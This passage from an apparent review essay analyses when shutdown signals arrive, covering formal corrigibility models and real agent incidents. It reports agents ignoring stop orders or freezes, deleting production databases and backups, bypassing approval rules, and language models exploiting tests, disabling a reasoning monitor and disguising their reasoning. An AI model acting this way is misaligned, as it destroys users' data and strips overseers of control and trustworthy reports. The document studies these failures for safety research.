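Milli and colleagues simulated this with a trial period of ten orders. When the robot's model left out some features that mattered to the human, the robot with the test earned more than one without it. The test did no harm when the model was complete.

This safeguard handles the early loss well because the robot obeys from its first action. In Carey's game, a faulty system in its trial period would take the safe action when ordered to, and the human's expected reward would be 1.5 even if the loss were moved to the first action. The order would also reveal the sign error, because no value of θ makes the safe action best under the faulty function.

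The protection ends once the robot passes the test, so its value depends on whether the test reveals every serious fault. Carey gives an example of a fault the test would miss. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. Whenever the human orders the good action, the robot records a correct prediction, so it passes the test perfectly. It then performs the bad action in every round. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

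A trial can also miss rare faults. If a fault shows up in one situation out of 100, a system has about a 90% chance of getting through ten orders without revealing it. At 2 seconds per order, the trial lasts 20 seconds, and the human's pace limits the system's speed only during that time. Most of the damage a fast system could do comes after the trial, when a system that takes 50 actions a second will meet the fault every 2 seconds on average. A longer trial would catch more faults, but it would need about 300 orders, or 10 minutes, to have a 95% chance of revealing one this rare.

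### What a correct model restores

Defenders of value learning, the approach in which a system learns what people want, reply that Carey's faulty systems break the assumptions of Theorem 1 of the off-switch game. Carey agrees that the theorem holds if the system's model is free of errors. In a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post about the assumptions behind the off-switch game, one of the post's authors writes that, as far as they know, Hadfield-Menell and the other CIRL authors never believed CIRL solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions.

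The dispute is therefore about how likely such errors are. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game, answered a related objection from MIRI in an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that a system would become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had given every other goal zero probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that a system stops listening when it expects to learn nothing more, which can happen before it is certain. He also thought that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would end up far from human values. Carey makes the more practical objection that a safe system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all those possibilities is intractable.

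Carey's simplest game supports Russell on one point, that a little doubt can be enough to make a system obey. Suppose the faulty system gave the correct reward function a 1% chance and assumed that the human makes mistakes 1% of the time. If she ordered the safe action, the system would obey, because a correct function with θ = 1 would explain her order better than a mistake would. A chance of just over 0.5% would be enough. Milli and colleagues similarly find that a robot errs towards obedience if its model includes irrelevant features, and obeys too little if its model lacks relevant ones.

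But the system with 1% doubt is safe only if it receives the order before it acts. Without the order, the risky action has an expected value of about 27.5 and the safe one 1, so the system takes the risky action. It would choose the safe action without an order only if it assigned the correct function a probability above about 52%. At probabilities between roughly 0.5% and 52%, a human order that arrives in time determines what the system does.

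Carey's system never has to decide whether to wait for the order, because the order always comes first. If it did have to decide, it would act without waiting, even though it would obey the order if it heard it. Hearing the order would raise its expected reward by only about 0.12, while waiting a single step would lower it by about 0.28 with a discount factor of 0.99.

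## Later shutdown definitions and the moment at which the stop arrives

In Carey's games, the human always speaks before the system acts. Researchers have since defined good shutdown behaviour in more general terms, but every definition must still specify when the human may act, what she knows by then, and what the agent has already done. Those choices determine how much of each guarantee still holds if the stop comes late.

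### One decision before the request and one after

Five years after those games, Carey returned to the problem with Tom Everitt. Carey and Everitt model a shutdown as five events in a fixed order:

1. The AI makes a first decision, D<sub>1</sub>.
2. The human makes a request, H. A request to shut down is H = 0.
3. The AI makes a second decision, D<sub>2</sub>, such as whether to obey.
4. The AI and any agents it has created either shut down (S = 0) or keep running.
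5. The human receives a utility U, where 0 stands for a neutral outcome.

The model separates obeying from shutting down because an AI can do one without the other. If the AI used its first decision to create helpers that ignore orders, it may be unable to shut down even if it obeys. A person can also shut it down by pulling the plug, whatever it decides.

An AI's policy is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

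- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, the AI shuts down with certainty. The "do" means that the condition also covers requests she would never make in practice.
- **Vigilance:** with probability 1, the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she has observed, shutting down has a higher expected utility than carrying on. She may also request it when there is no need.
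- **Caution:** E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0. If the AI shuts down regardless of what she requests, the outcome is on average no worse than neutral.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable policy has non-negative expected utility for the human. When shutting down looks better to a vigilant human, she asks for it and an obedient AI complies, so she gets the outcome of a shutdown. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. On average, therefore, E[U] is at least E[U<sub>S=0</sub>], and caution ensures that E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] is at least 0.

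Obedience and vigilance concern what happens from the request onwards. Only caution takes account of what the AI did before the request, because U<sub>S=0</sub> is the utility of shutting down after D<sub>1</sub> has happened. Carey and Everitt added caution because an AI could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that a vigilant human would never ask for it, but an AI that does its damage early also fails the condition.

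Suppose the file-deleting agent tidies file stores for a living. By the time anyone could stop it, an ordinary job has earned the user 1 point. One job in 1,000 goes to the wrong folder, where each deleted file costs her 1 point. With a stop delay of 11 seconds and 50 deletions a second, she loses 550 files in a bad job, so

E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] = 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 550 = 0.449

and the agent is cautious. At 100 deletions a second it finishes the folder before the stop takes effect. The loss is then 1,000 files, E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] is −0.001, and the guarantee no longer applies. The agent is as obedient as before and the user as vigilant, since there is nothing left for a request to save.

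Caution is an average, so it allows serious losses in individual cases. At the slower speed, the theorem holds, but one user in 1,000 still loses 550 files.

Vigilance is also less demanding than its name suggests, because the user must respond correctly to what she has noticed but doesn't have to notice it quickly. For the first 8 seconds of a bad job, she has noticed nothing. If most jobs go well, letting the agent run is the better choice given what she knows, so she counts as vigilant even though she stays silent.

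This changes if the model is applied at every step. Carey and Everitt suggest treating a long interaction as a series of shutdown problems, in which D<sub>2</sub> is the current decision and D<sub>1</sub> is everything before it. At 50 steps a second, the 2 seconds the user spends deciding are 100 steps in which she has seen the problem but has not asked for a shutdown, so she fails vigilance 100 times. The signal then takes 1 second to arrive, so the agent keeps running for 50 steps after she has asked, which breaks obedience if shutdown has to follow within the same step. On this reading, caution applies only to the time she takes to notice the problem.

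Shutdown instructability is explicitly a joint property of an agent and a particular human, so an agent could help satisfy it by slowing down. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the property requires constant supervision, which may be impractical.

A late stop weakens their result about human control less than their result about benefit. They call a policy non-obstructive if it does at least as well as shutting down, even after certain changes in what the human wants and how she behaves. They prove that this is equivalent to obedience and vigilance, as long as the changes do not undermine her vigilance. The result does not require caution, because it compares the policy with shutting down after D<sub>1</sub>. An agent that halts on request after deleting 550 files is non-obstructive, because shutting down at that moment would also leave the user without those files.

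The same gap appears in their analysis of older methods. Utility indifference, which adjusts an agent's score so that it neither seeks nor avoids shutdown, yields a weaker form of instructability under four assumptions. One is that E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] is at least 0 for every policy available to the agent. In effect, this assumes that nothing the agent can do before the request would leave the human worse off on average once it has shut down. The assumption is false for an agent with write access to a file store that has no backup.

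Designers could instead impose caution directly, as a constraint on what the agent may optimise. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that does this, but note that both caution and vigilance are defined in terms of the human's true utility function. A designer who could specify that function would have much less need for a shutdown button. As a substitute for caution, Carey and Everitt suggest penalties that favour small or reversible actions. Such a penalty might lead the file-deleting agent to move files to a recycle bin, which would lengthen the intervention window.

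### Shutdown that comes eventually

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, use a much weaker requirement than obedience. They mark certain states as safe, meaning that the agent cannot leave them after entering. In their basic model, an agent counts as not resisting shutdown if it ends up in one of these states.

They ask whether an agent that behaves well in testing will still do so in a slightly different setting. Suppose that in the test setting, every policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in any sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches a safe state in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided it does not "play dead". An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles a safe one but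 isn't. For fixed policies such as language models, they bound how fast the probability of not shutting down can grow as conditions move away from those tested.

The human takes no actions in this model. The agent shuts down by steering itself into a safe state, and the model does not require a request for this to happen. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their definition lets an agent resist for a time, even by improperly influencing the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later.

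A promise to shut down eventually, with no time limit, does very little to help someone trying to prevent harm. An agent that has ignored its operator for a year hasn't broken the promise, because it may still shut down tomorrow. An agent that deletes all 1,000 files and then switches itself off hasn't broken it either.

Knowing the value of N makes the guarantee more useful. If the agent takes fewer than 1,000 steps on average to shut down, the chance that it is still running after 10,000 steps is below 10%, since otherwise those long runs alone would bring the average to at least 1,000. At 50 steps a second, 10,000 steps take 200 seconds. The bound also limits the agent to fewer than 1,000 actions on average, but that is enough for an agent that deletes one file per step to empty the store.

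The extra step in the theorem is also an average, so the actual delay could be much longer. For example, the agent could have a one in 1,000 chance of running for another 1,000 steps.

Gunter and colleagues mention adding a deadline by counting a state as safe only if the agent has shut down within, say, 5 minutes of deployment. An agent that missed the deadline could then never reach a safe state, so a finite average would rule out missing it. One advantage is that nobody needs to notice anything. But the file-deleting agent could delete 15,000 files in 5 minutes, so the designers would have to base the deadline on how long the harm takes. A deadline may also fit poorly with the theorem, which excludes cases of playing dead. A shutdown one second too late seems to be such a case, because it looks almost exactly like one that came in time.

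The paper argues that an agent that doesn't resist shutdown would probably do limited damage, because people would shut it down as soon as they noticed bad behaviour. This is plausible if the harm is slow and the agent stops promptly. But eventual shutdown doesn't require the agent to stop promptly, and the model measures time only in steps. Gunter and colleagues list the lack of continuous time among the model's limitations, though they expect their results to carry over to continuous time.

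### When the assistant sees more than the human

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant, so her answer is always useful. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops that assumption, and its main example is about deleting files.

A user wants her assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant gets a piece of code from another agent. The code is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. These are also equally likely, and only the assistant knows which it has. Running the code has the following value to both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

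| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

The assistant can run the code at once, drop the plan, or wait for the user to say yes or no. If it always waits, the user can base her decision only on her version number. On version 1.0, the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she says no. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she says yes. The expected value of always waiting is half of 2, or 1.

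They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The user still says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0. Legacy code gives them +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, and modern code gives them 0 and +5, for an average of 7/4. The whole gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the user would have refused because she could not rule out modern code.

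This makes acting without approval the best policy, although the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. Slow answers aren't the cause either, since she answers instantly and asking her carries no penalty.

In this example, each side knows something the other doesn't. If the assistant could also see the version number, it would know everything the user knows, so it could run the code in the two good cases, drop it in the two bad ones, and earn an average of 2 without asking. The paper proves more generally that when the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never waits. When the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's, there is one in which it always waits.

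The assistant could instead tell the user which code it has. She could then make the right choice in every case, and deferring each time would also be worth 2. But reading the message takes time, which could reduce the value of asking. Before any reduction, asking is worth 2.5 for modern code and 1.5 for legacy code, while running the code without asking is worth 0 and 1 respectively. The assistant would therefore ask about modern code as long as the reduction was below 2.5, but would stop asking about legacy code once it passed 0.5. If the reduction were 1, the assistant would run legacy code without approval even though it could tell the user exactly which code it has.

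Giving the user better information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, it runs one type of code without asking, and the expected value rises from 1 to 4/3. Similarly, a clearer display for a supervisor could lead to fewer requests for her approval.

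These policies are optimal by the shared payoff, but they are still a concern, according to the paper, because a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. The concern is greater with fast agents, since the paper lists faster computation as one reason an AI may observe more than a person does. In the 2 seconds the human needs to answer, an agent that observes its surroundings 50 times a second makes 100 observations that her answer doesn't take into account.

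### Paying the agent to wait

The robot in the off-switch game waits only if the human's answer is worth the delay. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead rewards waiting for its own sake. The agent's score has five parts, from heaviest to lightest: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing the task. The designers must set the weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the other four parts.

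For instance, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy the paper's conditions when task scores range from −1 to 1 and the side-effect penalty is either 0 or 1. The agent scores 7 on the first part if it waits and −7 if it acts alone, a difference of 14. It could gain at most 13 in return by acting alone (8 on truthfulness, 3 on side effects and 2 on the task), so it waits.

Under the paper's single-step theorem, every optimal policy waits for approval whatever the agent has observed, leaves the switch alone, sends only truthful messages, keeps side effects to a minimum, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. The result is exact, and it holds even when waiting for an answer loses value, because that loss counts as part of the task score and the weights already allow for the worst possible task score. The agent therefore waits however slow the supervisor is, and presumably even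 if the supervisor never answers.

Waiting does not guarantee a good outcome. In one of the paper's examples, the action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the supervisor approves everything, so the human gets −2 even though the agent behaves perfectly. To prove a net benefit, the paper adds two conditions from Carey and Everitt, vigilance and caution. Caution is much easier to satisfy here because the agent has only sent a message by the time the human decides, so the condition concerns only the state of the world before the agent acts.

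In this model, no harm occurs before the human approves an action, but there is no protection against harm afterwards because an approved action runs to its end. If she approves "delete this folder" by mistake, she cannot stop the deletion before all 1,000 files are gone.

A multi-step version repeats the game for T rounds and lets the agent create other agents, which inherit its five values. It also allows for imperfect learning and planning. Let ε stand for the combined error. The probability that at any point the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step is then at most ε times a constant, times

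1 + 1/γ + 1/γ<sup>2</sup> + … + 1/γ<sup>T−1</sup>

where γ is the discount factor. With no error, the bound is zero. With some error, it grows very fast. If γ is 0.5, the sum is 1,023 after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty, which is 40 seconds of work if each approval takes 2 seconds. A smaller γ makes the sum larger still.

The proof also needs a small γ, unless the designers cap the rewards. The appendix gives an upper limit of 1/3 in the most favourable case, but the true limit seems to be below 1/9. This is because the margin for avoiding side effects must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights. The margin is at most the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times the fourth weight. With γ at 1/9, a reward two rounds ahead counts for about 1% as much as one now, so the agent has little reason to resist shutdown anyway.

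The model represents gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 (full control) to 1 (no control). If the agent commits none of the failures above, the probability that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most e<sup>−λ²/(2T)</sup>. For a level of 0.9 and ten rounds, this bound is 96%, which rules out almost nothing, although the real probability may be far lower.

The guarantee of net benefit over many rounds is weaker still. It requires g, the worst expected task score in a safe round, to be at least B, the largest score possible in any round. Every safe round would therefore have to score B, and the formula would then allow no error.

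The paper suggests optionally penalizing late shutdown by multiplying the value of being off by 1 minus the meter reading. This works only if that value is positive. If it is 0, as in the original off-switch game, there is no penalty, and if it is negative, a late shutdown scores better than an early one.

Neither theorem bounds how much harm an agent does before a stop takes effect. The single-step result guarantees that the agent won't start an action without approval, and the multi-step result limits how often it starts one without approval, at least when errors are tiny and rounds are few. The damage an approved action can do depends on what the designers let it contain.

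### A signal that arrives during the action

In all of these models, an action finishes before anyone can interrupt it. But Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, allows a signal to arrive during an action. He treats shutdown as one kind of update to an agent's goal, and calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no reason to avoid updates sent through designated channels.

At every step, the agent chooses an action and sets a bit that determines whether it will accept an update that arrives during that action. It can reject updates without penalty, so it no longer needs to disable a button or deceive anybody to avoid them. The transformation then replaces the agent's reward for each action with the long-term value the action would have had if the agent had rejected updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. The agent receives this reward after choosing the action but before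 carrying it out, and later rewards do not affect its choices.

Invented numbers for a grid like the one in DeepMind's off-switch test illustrate the effect. Reaching the goal directly is worth 40, and a detour to disable the shutdown signal lowers this to 36. The direct route carries a 50% chance of a signal, and an agent that accepts the signal then earns nothing. The bonus is 1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
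|---|---|---|
| Go directly, reject signals | 40 | 40 |
| Go directly, accept signals | 20 | 41 |
| Disable the signal first, reject signals | 36 | 36 |
| Disable the signal first, accept signals | 36 | 37 |

Under the original goal, the best choice is to go directly and refuse to stop. If designers simply forced the agent to accept signals, it would choose the detour, much as Carey's faulty system did. After the transformation, the best choice is to go directly and accept the signal if it comes.

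Hudson also proves that a transformed goal is interruptible, meaning that the prospect of a stop halfway through an action doesn't change which actions are best. The agent receives its reward when the action begins, so it loses nothing if someone cuts the action short. For the file-deleting agent, "delete this folder" can therefore be one action, and a signal can still end it at file 550. Unlike the delivery robot trained with Sarsa, the agent also has no reason to work faster to beat the signal.

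But the agent has no reason to work more slowly either. Hudson proves that the transformation does not reduce performance before the first signal, because the agent chooses the same actions the original goal would favour. If that goal is flawed, these include harmful actions, as with utility indifference. Hudson acknowledges that an agent that accepts updates may do significant damage before anyone can request an update, and suggests combining the transformation with incentives for conservative actions.

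The protection also covers only designated channels. One of Hudson's grid experiments has two shutdown tiles, and the agent is meant to accept the signal from the designated one and disable the other. An operator who finds the designated signal too slow and cuts the power instead may be using a channel that the agent has reason to block, unless the designers designated that channel too.

In that experiment, trained agents with the transformed goal usually showed the intended behaviour. Agents trained in the standard way, agents given extra rewards for updates and agents hard-coded to accept updates almost never did.

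Hudson then tested three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) on programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and, if it detected an intention to cheat, shut them down before they could output any code. In one condition, they could disable the monitor. In another, the prompt also described the transformed goal.

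| | Could disable the monitor | With the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to exploit the tests | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 17.3% | 0.1% |

This is a large change for a prompt alone, but the models did not cheat any less. They stopped interfering with the monitor, which caught nearly every attempt to cheat. This helped because the monitor, itself a language model, gave its verdict before any code was released. If the code had been released first, the same cooperative models would have delivered an exploit in about nine runs out of ten.

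### Requests that count only in some circumstances

Thorstad proposes to define the shutdown problem relative to a set of circumstances, C, because people may want different behaviour in different situations. An agent should shut down when someone asks it to in C, should not try to prevent such requests in C, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, he takes C to be the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

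This allows for timing, because designers could limit C to moments when a stop would still prevent the harm. An agent that delayed by even a few seconds at one of those moments would then fail, though slowness after the damage is done would matter little. Thorstad does not develop this idea, but he describes the aim as being able to shut agents down before they cause a catastrophe. The two conditions do not guarantee this, because the first applies only once somebody has made a request, and the second only rules out trying to prevent one. If an agent passes through every circumstance in C before anyone can ask it to stop, and isn't hurrying to avoid a request, it meets both conditions without ever having to shut down.

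## How long people take to notice and stop deployed agents

The definitions of safe shutdown leave the stop delay as an unknown that must be set for each agent and supervisor. Evidence about this delay in deployed agents is patchy. Incident records show which part of the delay mattered in a particular case but usually don't give a time. Software tests show what happens after somebody presses stop, and experiments with simulated robots and vehicles show what agents learn from late stops.

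### What 695 incident records contain

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 incidents in which an agent failed the people who were using or encountering it. They searched two public repositories of reported AI incidents, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for the names of known agent products, an "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in the titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates, and they dropped 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure between the agent and people.

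Of the 2,775 records the search passed over, 280 were checked, and 23 of those belonged in the collection. If that rate holds for the rest, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents and found roughly three quarters of the total.

Two of the researchers then sorted the incidents into two levels of autonomy and 12 kinds of failure, with some incidents counted under several kinds. At low autonomy, the user takes part in each contribution the agent makes, while at high autonomy the agent leads and the user only delegates, approves or observes. To test their agreement, both researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.95 for the level of autonomy and 0.91 for "no timely intervention", the kind of failure most relevant to timing.

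Five of the 12 kinds concern part of the stop delay or the intervention window. The last column matches these five to those terms, which Wang and colleagues do not use.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | High autonomy | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 | Noticing |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | Noticing |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 54 | A window too short to use |
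| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 | The stop taking effect |
| No effective repair | 42 | 20 | Undoing the harm |

In the 60 cases of "no timely intervention", people could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop the action before it took effect. The agent was working at high autonomy in 54 of them, which is 22% of the 242 high-autonomy incidents. The other 6 are about 1% of the 453 low-autonomy incidents.

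The gap is large, but Wang and colleagues draw no inference from such differences, because the counts include only incidents that somebody chose to report. The coding also accounts for some of the gap. A user who takes part in every contribution usually has a chance to object before the next one, so a low-autonomy incident hardly qualifies unless the output itself causes the harm. One that did qualify was an Apple notification, sent before the final of a darts championship, that said a player had already won it.

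The figure of 54 does not measure speed either. "High autonomy" covers both an agent whose user approves a plan before it starts and one whose user reads a summary afterwards. In the off-switch game these are opposite cases, since the first robot waits and the second acts at once. High-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years, when agents were more capable, so greater capability may explain some of the difference.

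Neither repository records how many actions an agent took after the last human input, whether a checkpoint existed, or whether anyone could undo the harm. The 54 cases therefore show that the time to intervene sometimes runs out before anyone can act, which most of the formal models rule out by their order of moves. The cases don't show how often this happens or how many seconds late people are.

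### Noticing

The longest delays come before anyone knows there is something to stop. In 2020, a bot built on the language model GPT-3 answered questions on Reddit for about a week, and readers thought a person had written its comments. An engineer eventually identified it. An agent that takes 50 actions a second would take about 30 million in a week. In the 3 seconds that the file store's owner needs to decide and send a signal, it would take only 150.

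A person who is present may also be unable to see what an agent is doing. One user asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, to tidy up a desktop, and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. This is similar to the invented example of the file-deleting agent, except that the supervisor in that example needs only 8 seconds to notice.

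Two further cases in the collection differ in whether anyone could have noticed in time. In one, an attacker used the dashboard of a cryptocurrency trading agent to give it deceptive instructions. The instructions sat in a queue, which left some time to notice them, but nobody saw them until 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200, had left the wallet. In the other, somebody tricked an agent at a financial services firm into exporting 45,000 customer records. The system logged the export only after the data had left, so a supervisor who relied on that log could not have noticed in time.

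Attention can also fade because a system works well. Wang and colleagues include a fatal 2016 crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which the driver had used regularly for months. Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes of his last trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. Hands on the wheel are only a rough sign of attention, but the case suggests that a stop delay measured while people are new to a system may underestimate the delay once they trust it.

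None of this establishes a typical time to notice, and collecting more press reports would not either. Press reports leave out many of the shortest delays, because there is usually nothing to report when someone stops an agent in time. They also leave out every case where nobody ever notices the harm. An average of the reported delays could therefore be too high or too low.

Such delays do not violate Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition, but the off-switch game does not include them, because the human in that game knows from the start what the action is worth.

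### Deciding

People who see a mistake do not always act on it immediately. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), human experts supervised a simulated car and took the controls when it drove badly. On several occasions the expert did not react in time. On others, the expert could see the car slowly going wrong but may have waited in case it recovered. Sometimes the expert took over too late to prevent a crash.

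The experiment's design partly caused these delays. The researchers gave the experts a target for how much error to tolerate and raised it as the car's driving improved, to imitate growing trust. They report that delays also arose when the target was disregarded. The experiment did not measure the delays in seconds.

In this model, each of the agent's actions has a cost, which is higher for worse actions. The expert adds up the costs over the current step and the previous w steps, and takes over when the sum exceeds a threshold α. The threshold is lower for an attentive expert than for a distracted or trusting one.

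Suppose that w is 30 and that a car drifts out of its lane, adding an error of 0.1 per step. An expert with a threshold of 1 takes over after 11 steps, and a more trusting expert with a threshold of 2 takes over after 21. If the car drifts half as fast, the first expert takes over after 21 steps. The more trusting expert never does, because the sum covers only the latest 31 steps and so never exceeds 1.55. The stop delay in this model therefore depends on the kind of error and on how much the agent's past behaviour has led the expert to tolerate.

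A serious error can push the sum over the threshold in one step, so the expert reacts to it immediately. But the sum includes the action just taken, so the takeover always comes after the action that triggered it. That is soon enough when a car is still some way from the next one, but it would be too late if the action were a single command that erases a disk.

In 2026, an agent deleted the production database of a firm called PocketOS. According to the reports that Wang and colleagues cite, the agent was a version of the coding tool Cursor and was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers try out changes. It used an access token that was issued for managing domains but also allowed it to delete production data. It erased the database and every volume-level backup in roughly nine seconds.

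Nine seconds is less than the 11 seconds that the hypothetical supervisor needs to stop the file-deleting agent, so even somebody watching closely would probably have been too late. It is also the longest estimate of the time available to intervene, since some of the data had presumably gone well before the ninth second. A surviving backup would have given people much longer to help, so the agent shortened that time by deleting the backups.

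### An order that came early enough

An agent can delete a database even when the instruction to stop comes in time. In July 2025, a company founder using Replit's coding agent had put it under an explicit freeze and repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent still ran destructive commands on a live system and deleted the production database. The founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

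The founder gave his order before the deletion began, just as the human in the off-switch game and in Carey's games gives it before the agent does any harm, but the agent went ahead anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore use the case as an example of "insufficient control". They argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is a request the agent weighs against others, not a boundary it cannot cross.

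In Orseau and Armstrong's terms, the freeze was in the history, but no mechanism turned it into an interruption. The case is therefore evidence against assuming that an agent will obey an order given in time. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly a person could have intervened, because the founder was relying on the freeze and had no particular reason to watch for a deletion.

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro bypassed a rule that normally requires two people to approve changes to production systems, because it had inherited an engineer's elevated access. It decided to delete and recreate an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China was offline for roughly 13 hours. That figure includes the time spent on repairs. Press reports often give the length of an outage, which is easily mistaken for the time somebody needed to stop the agent.

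### Reaching a control that works

Sometimes people quickly notice a problem and decide to stop the agent, but cannot make it stop. In early 2026, a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw start deleting emails in her inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued. She had to terminate the process from her computer, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

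Most of the stop delay in this case was the time between her first command and her reaching a control that worked. The outcome would have been the same whether the agent read her messages and ignored them or checked for messages only after finishing a batch of deletions. In the theory, however, an agent that ignores a command violates obedience, while one that checks too rarely has the same problem as an agent that can be interrupted only between long options.

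Older systems were also hard to stop. A 2018 entry in the AI Incident Database describes an Australian telecommunications firm's bot that dispatched field technicians when it detected incidents. It kept sending them out by mistake while staff were trying to stop it, and halting the bot did not bring back the people and equipment already on the road. In a much smaller case from 2017, an Amazon Alexa began to play loud music at 2 a.m. while its owner was out. He could not stop it from his phone, and his neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged it.

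In both the Meta and the Alexa case, the control that finally worked was separate from the one people normally used to direct the system. This matters for models in which the human has one reliable button, because a person may press several buttons before one works, and the stop delay includes the failed attempts. Carey's button states need similar care, because the inbox owner's agent could be stopped throughout, but only by somebody sitting at the computer.

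### A stop that halts only the next action

Software can also report a stop that has not happened yet. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a test of Crewroom, its author's own harness (the software that connects a language model to its tools). He ran it in a mode that handles one request and then exits. While the agent was running a 30-second command, he pressed Ctrl-C, the usual way to interrupt a program. The harness immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and had its full effect. The program exited after about 30 seconds with the code that normally means success. This happened in all three runs.

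A person reading the screen would have estimated the delay between signal and halt at close to zero, but the actual delay was the time the command had left to run. Suppose the file-deleting agent worked through this harness and deleted its folder with one 20-second command. If a person noticed 8 seconds in and pressed stop at 10 seconds, the screen would show that the command had been aborted, but all 1,000 files would be gone 10 seconds later. The person would think the deletion had stopped, so they might not look for a backup until much later.

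The false report can also mislead the agent, because the model receives the same message. If the command was a payment, the model might reasonably send it again because the message indicates that it never went through.

The stop otherwise worked. In tests, the harness started no new tools and sent no new requests to the model after accepting a stop. This is the same order of events as in safe interruptibility, but the time step lasts as long as the running command, which can take from a fraction of a second to several minutes.

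In this harness, the stop function did not end the running command, but killing the whole engine did in all three of the author's runs. In some other harnesses, a command survives even a crash. The document also describes a fault in which an approval request stays on the screen after a stop, so clicking "allow" a little later triggers the step the stop was meant to prevent.

Three runs show that the fault is real but not how common it is. If the command kept running in only 37% of cases, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing this in all three runs. Rare faults are even harder to measure this way. One of the author's own stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and he never found out why. He also built the harness himself, and nobody else checked his results.

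### What agents learn from late stops

Orseau and Armstrong's theorem still holds when every signal is late, because the agent learns its task from the reward and is meant to learn nothing from being interrupted. But the designers of many robots have no reliable reward function, so they treat each intervention as a sign that the robot did something wrong, and train it to behave so that people intervene less. These robots can learn the wrong thing from a late signal.

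Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested this in simulation with two methods. RLIF, which other researchers introduced in 2024, gives the agent a reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise. RIFT, their own method, starts from a prior policy π<sub>0</sub>, typically one that has learned part of the task by imitation, and also penalises departures from it. The reward for action a in state s is in effect

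−φ(s, a) − ω D(π(s), π<sub>0</sub>(s))

where φ is the probability of an intervention, D measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old one's, and ω sets the weight of that difference, usually 0.001.

The supervisor was a program that knew the best policy and pressed an emergency stop when the agent's action was too much worse than the best action. In the delay experiment, the stop came a fixed number of steps after the action that triggered it. Pronovost and colleagues then removed the supervisor and measured how often the trained agent completed its task. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

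| Delay in steps | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% ± 16 | 99% |
| 4 | 46% ± 21 | 99% |
| 8 | 27% ± 25 | 100% |
| 12 | 44% ± 19 | 99% |
| 16 | 39% ± 20 | 99% |
| 20 | 35% ± 27 | 99% |
| 32 | 1% ± 2 | 99% |
| 64 | 2% ± 3 | 99% |

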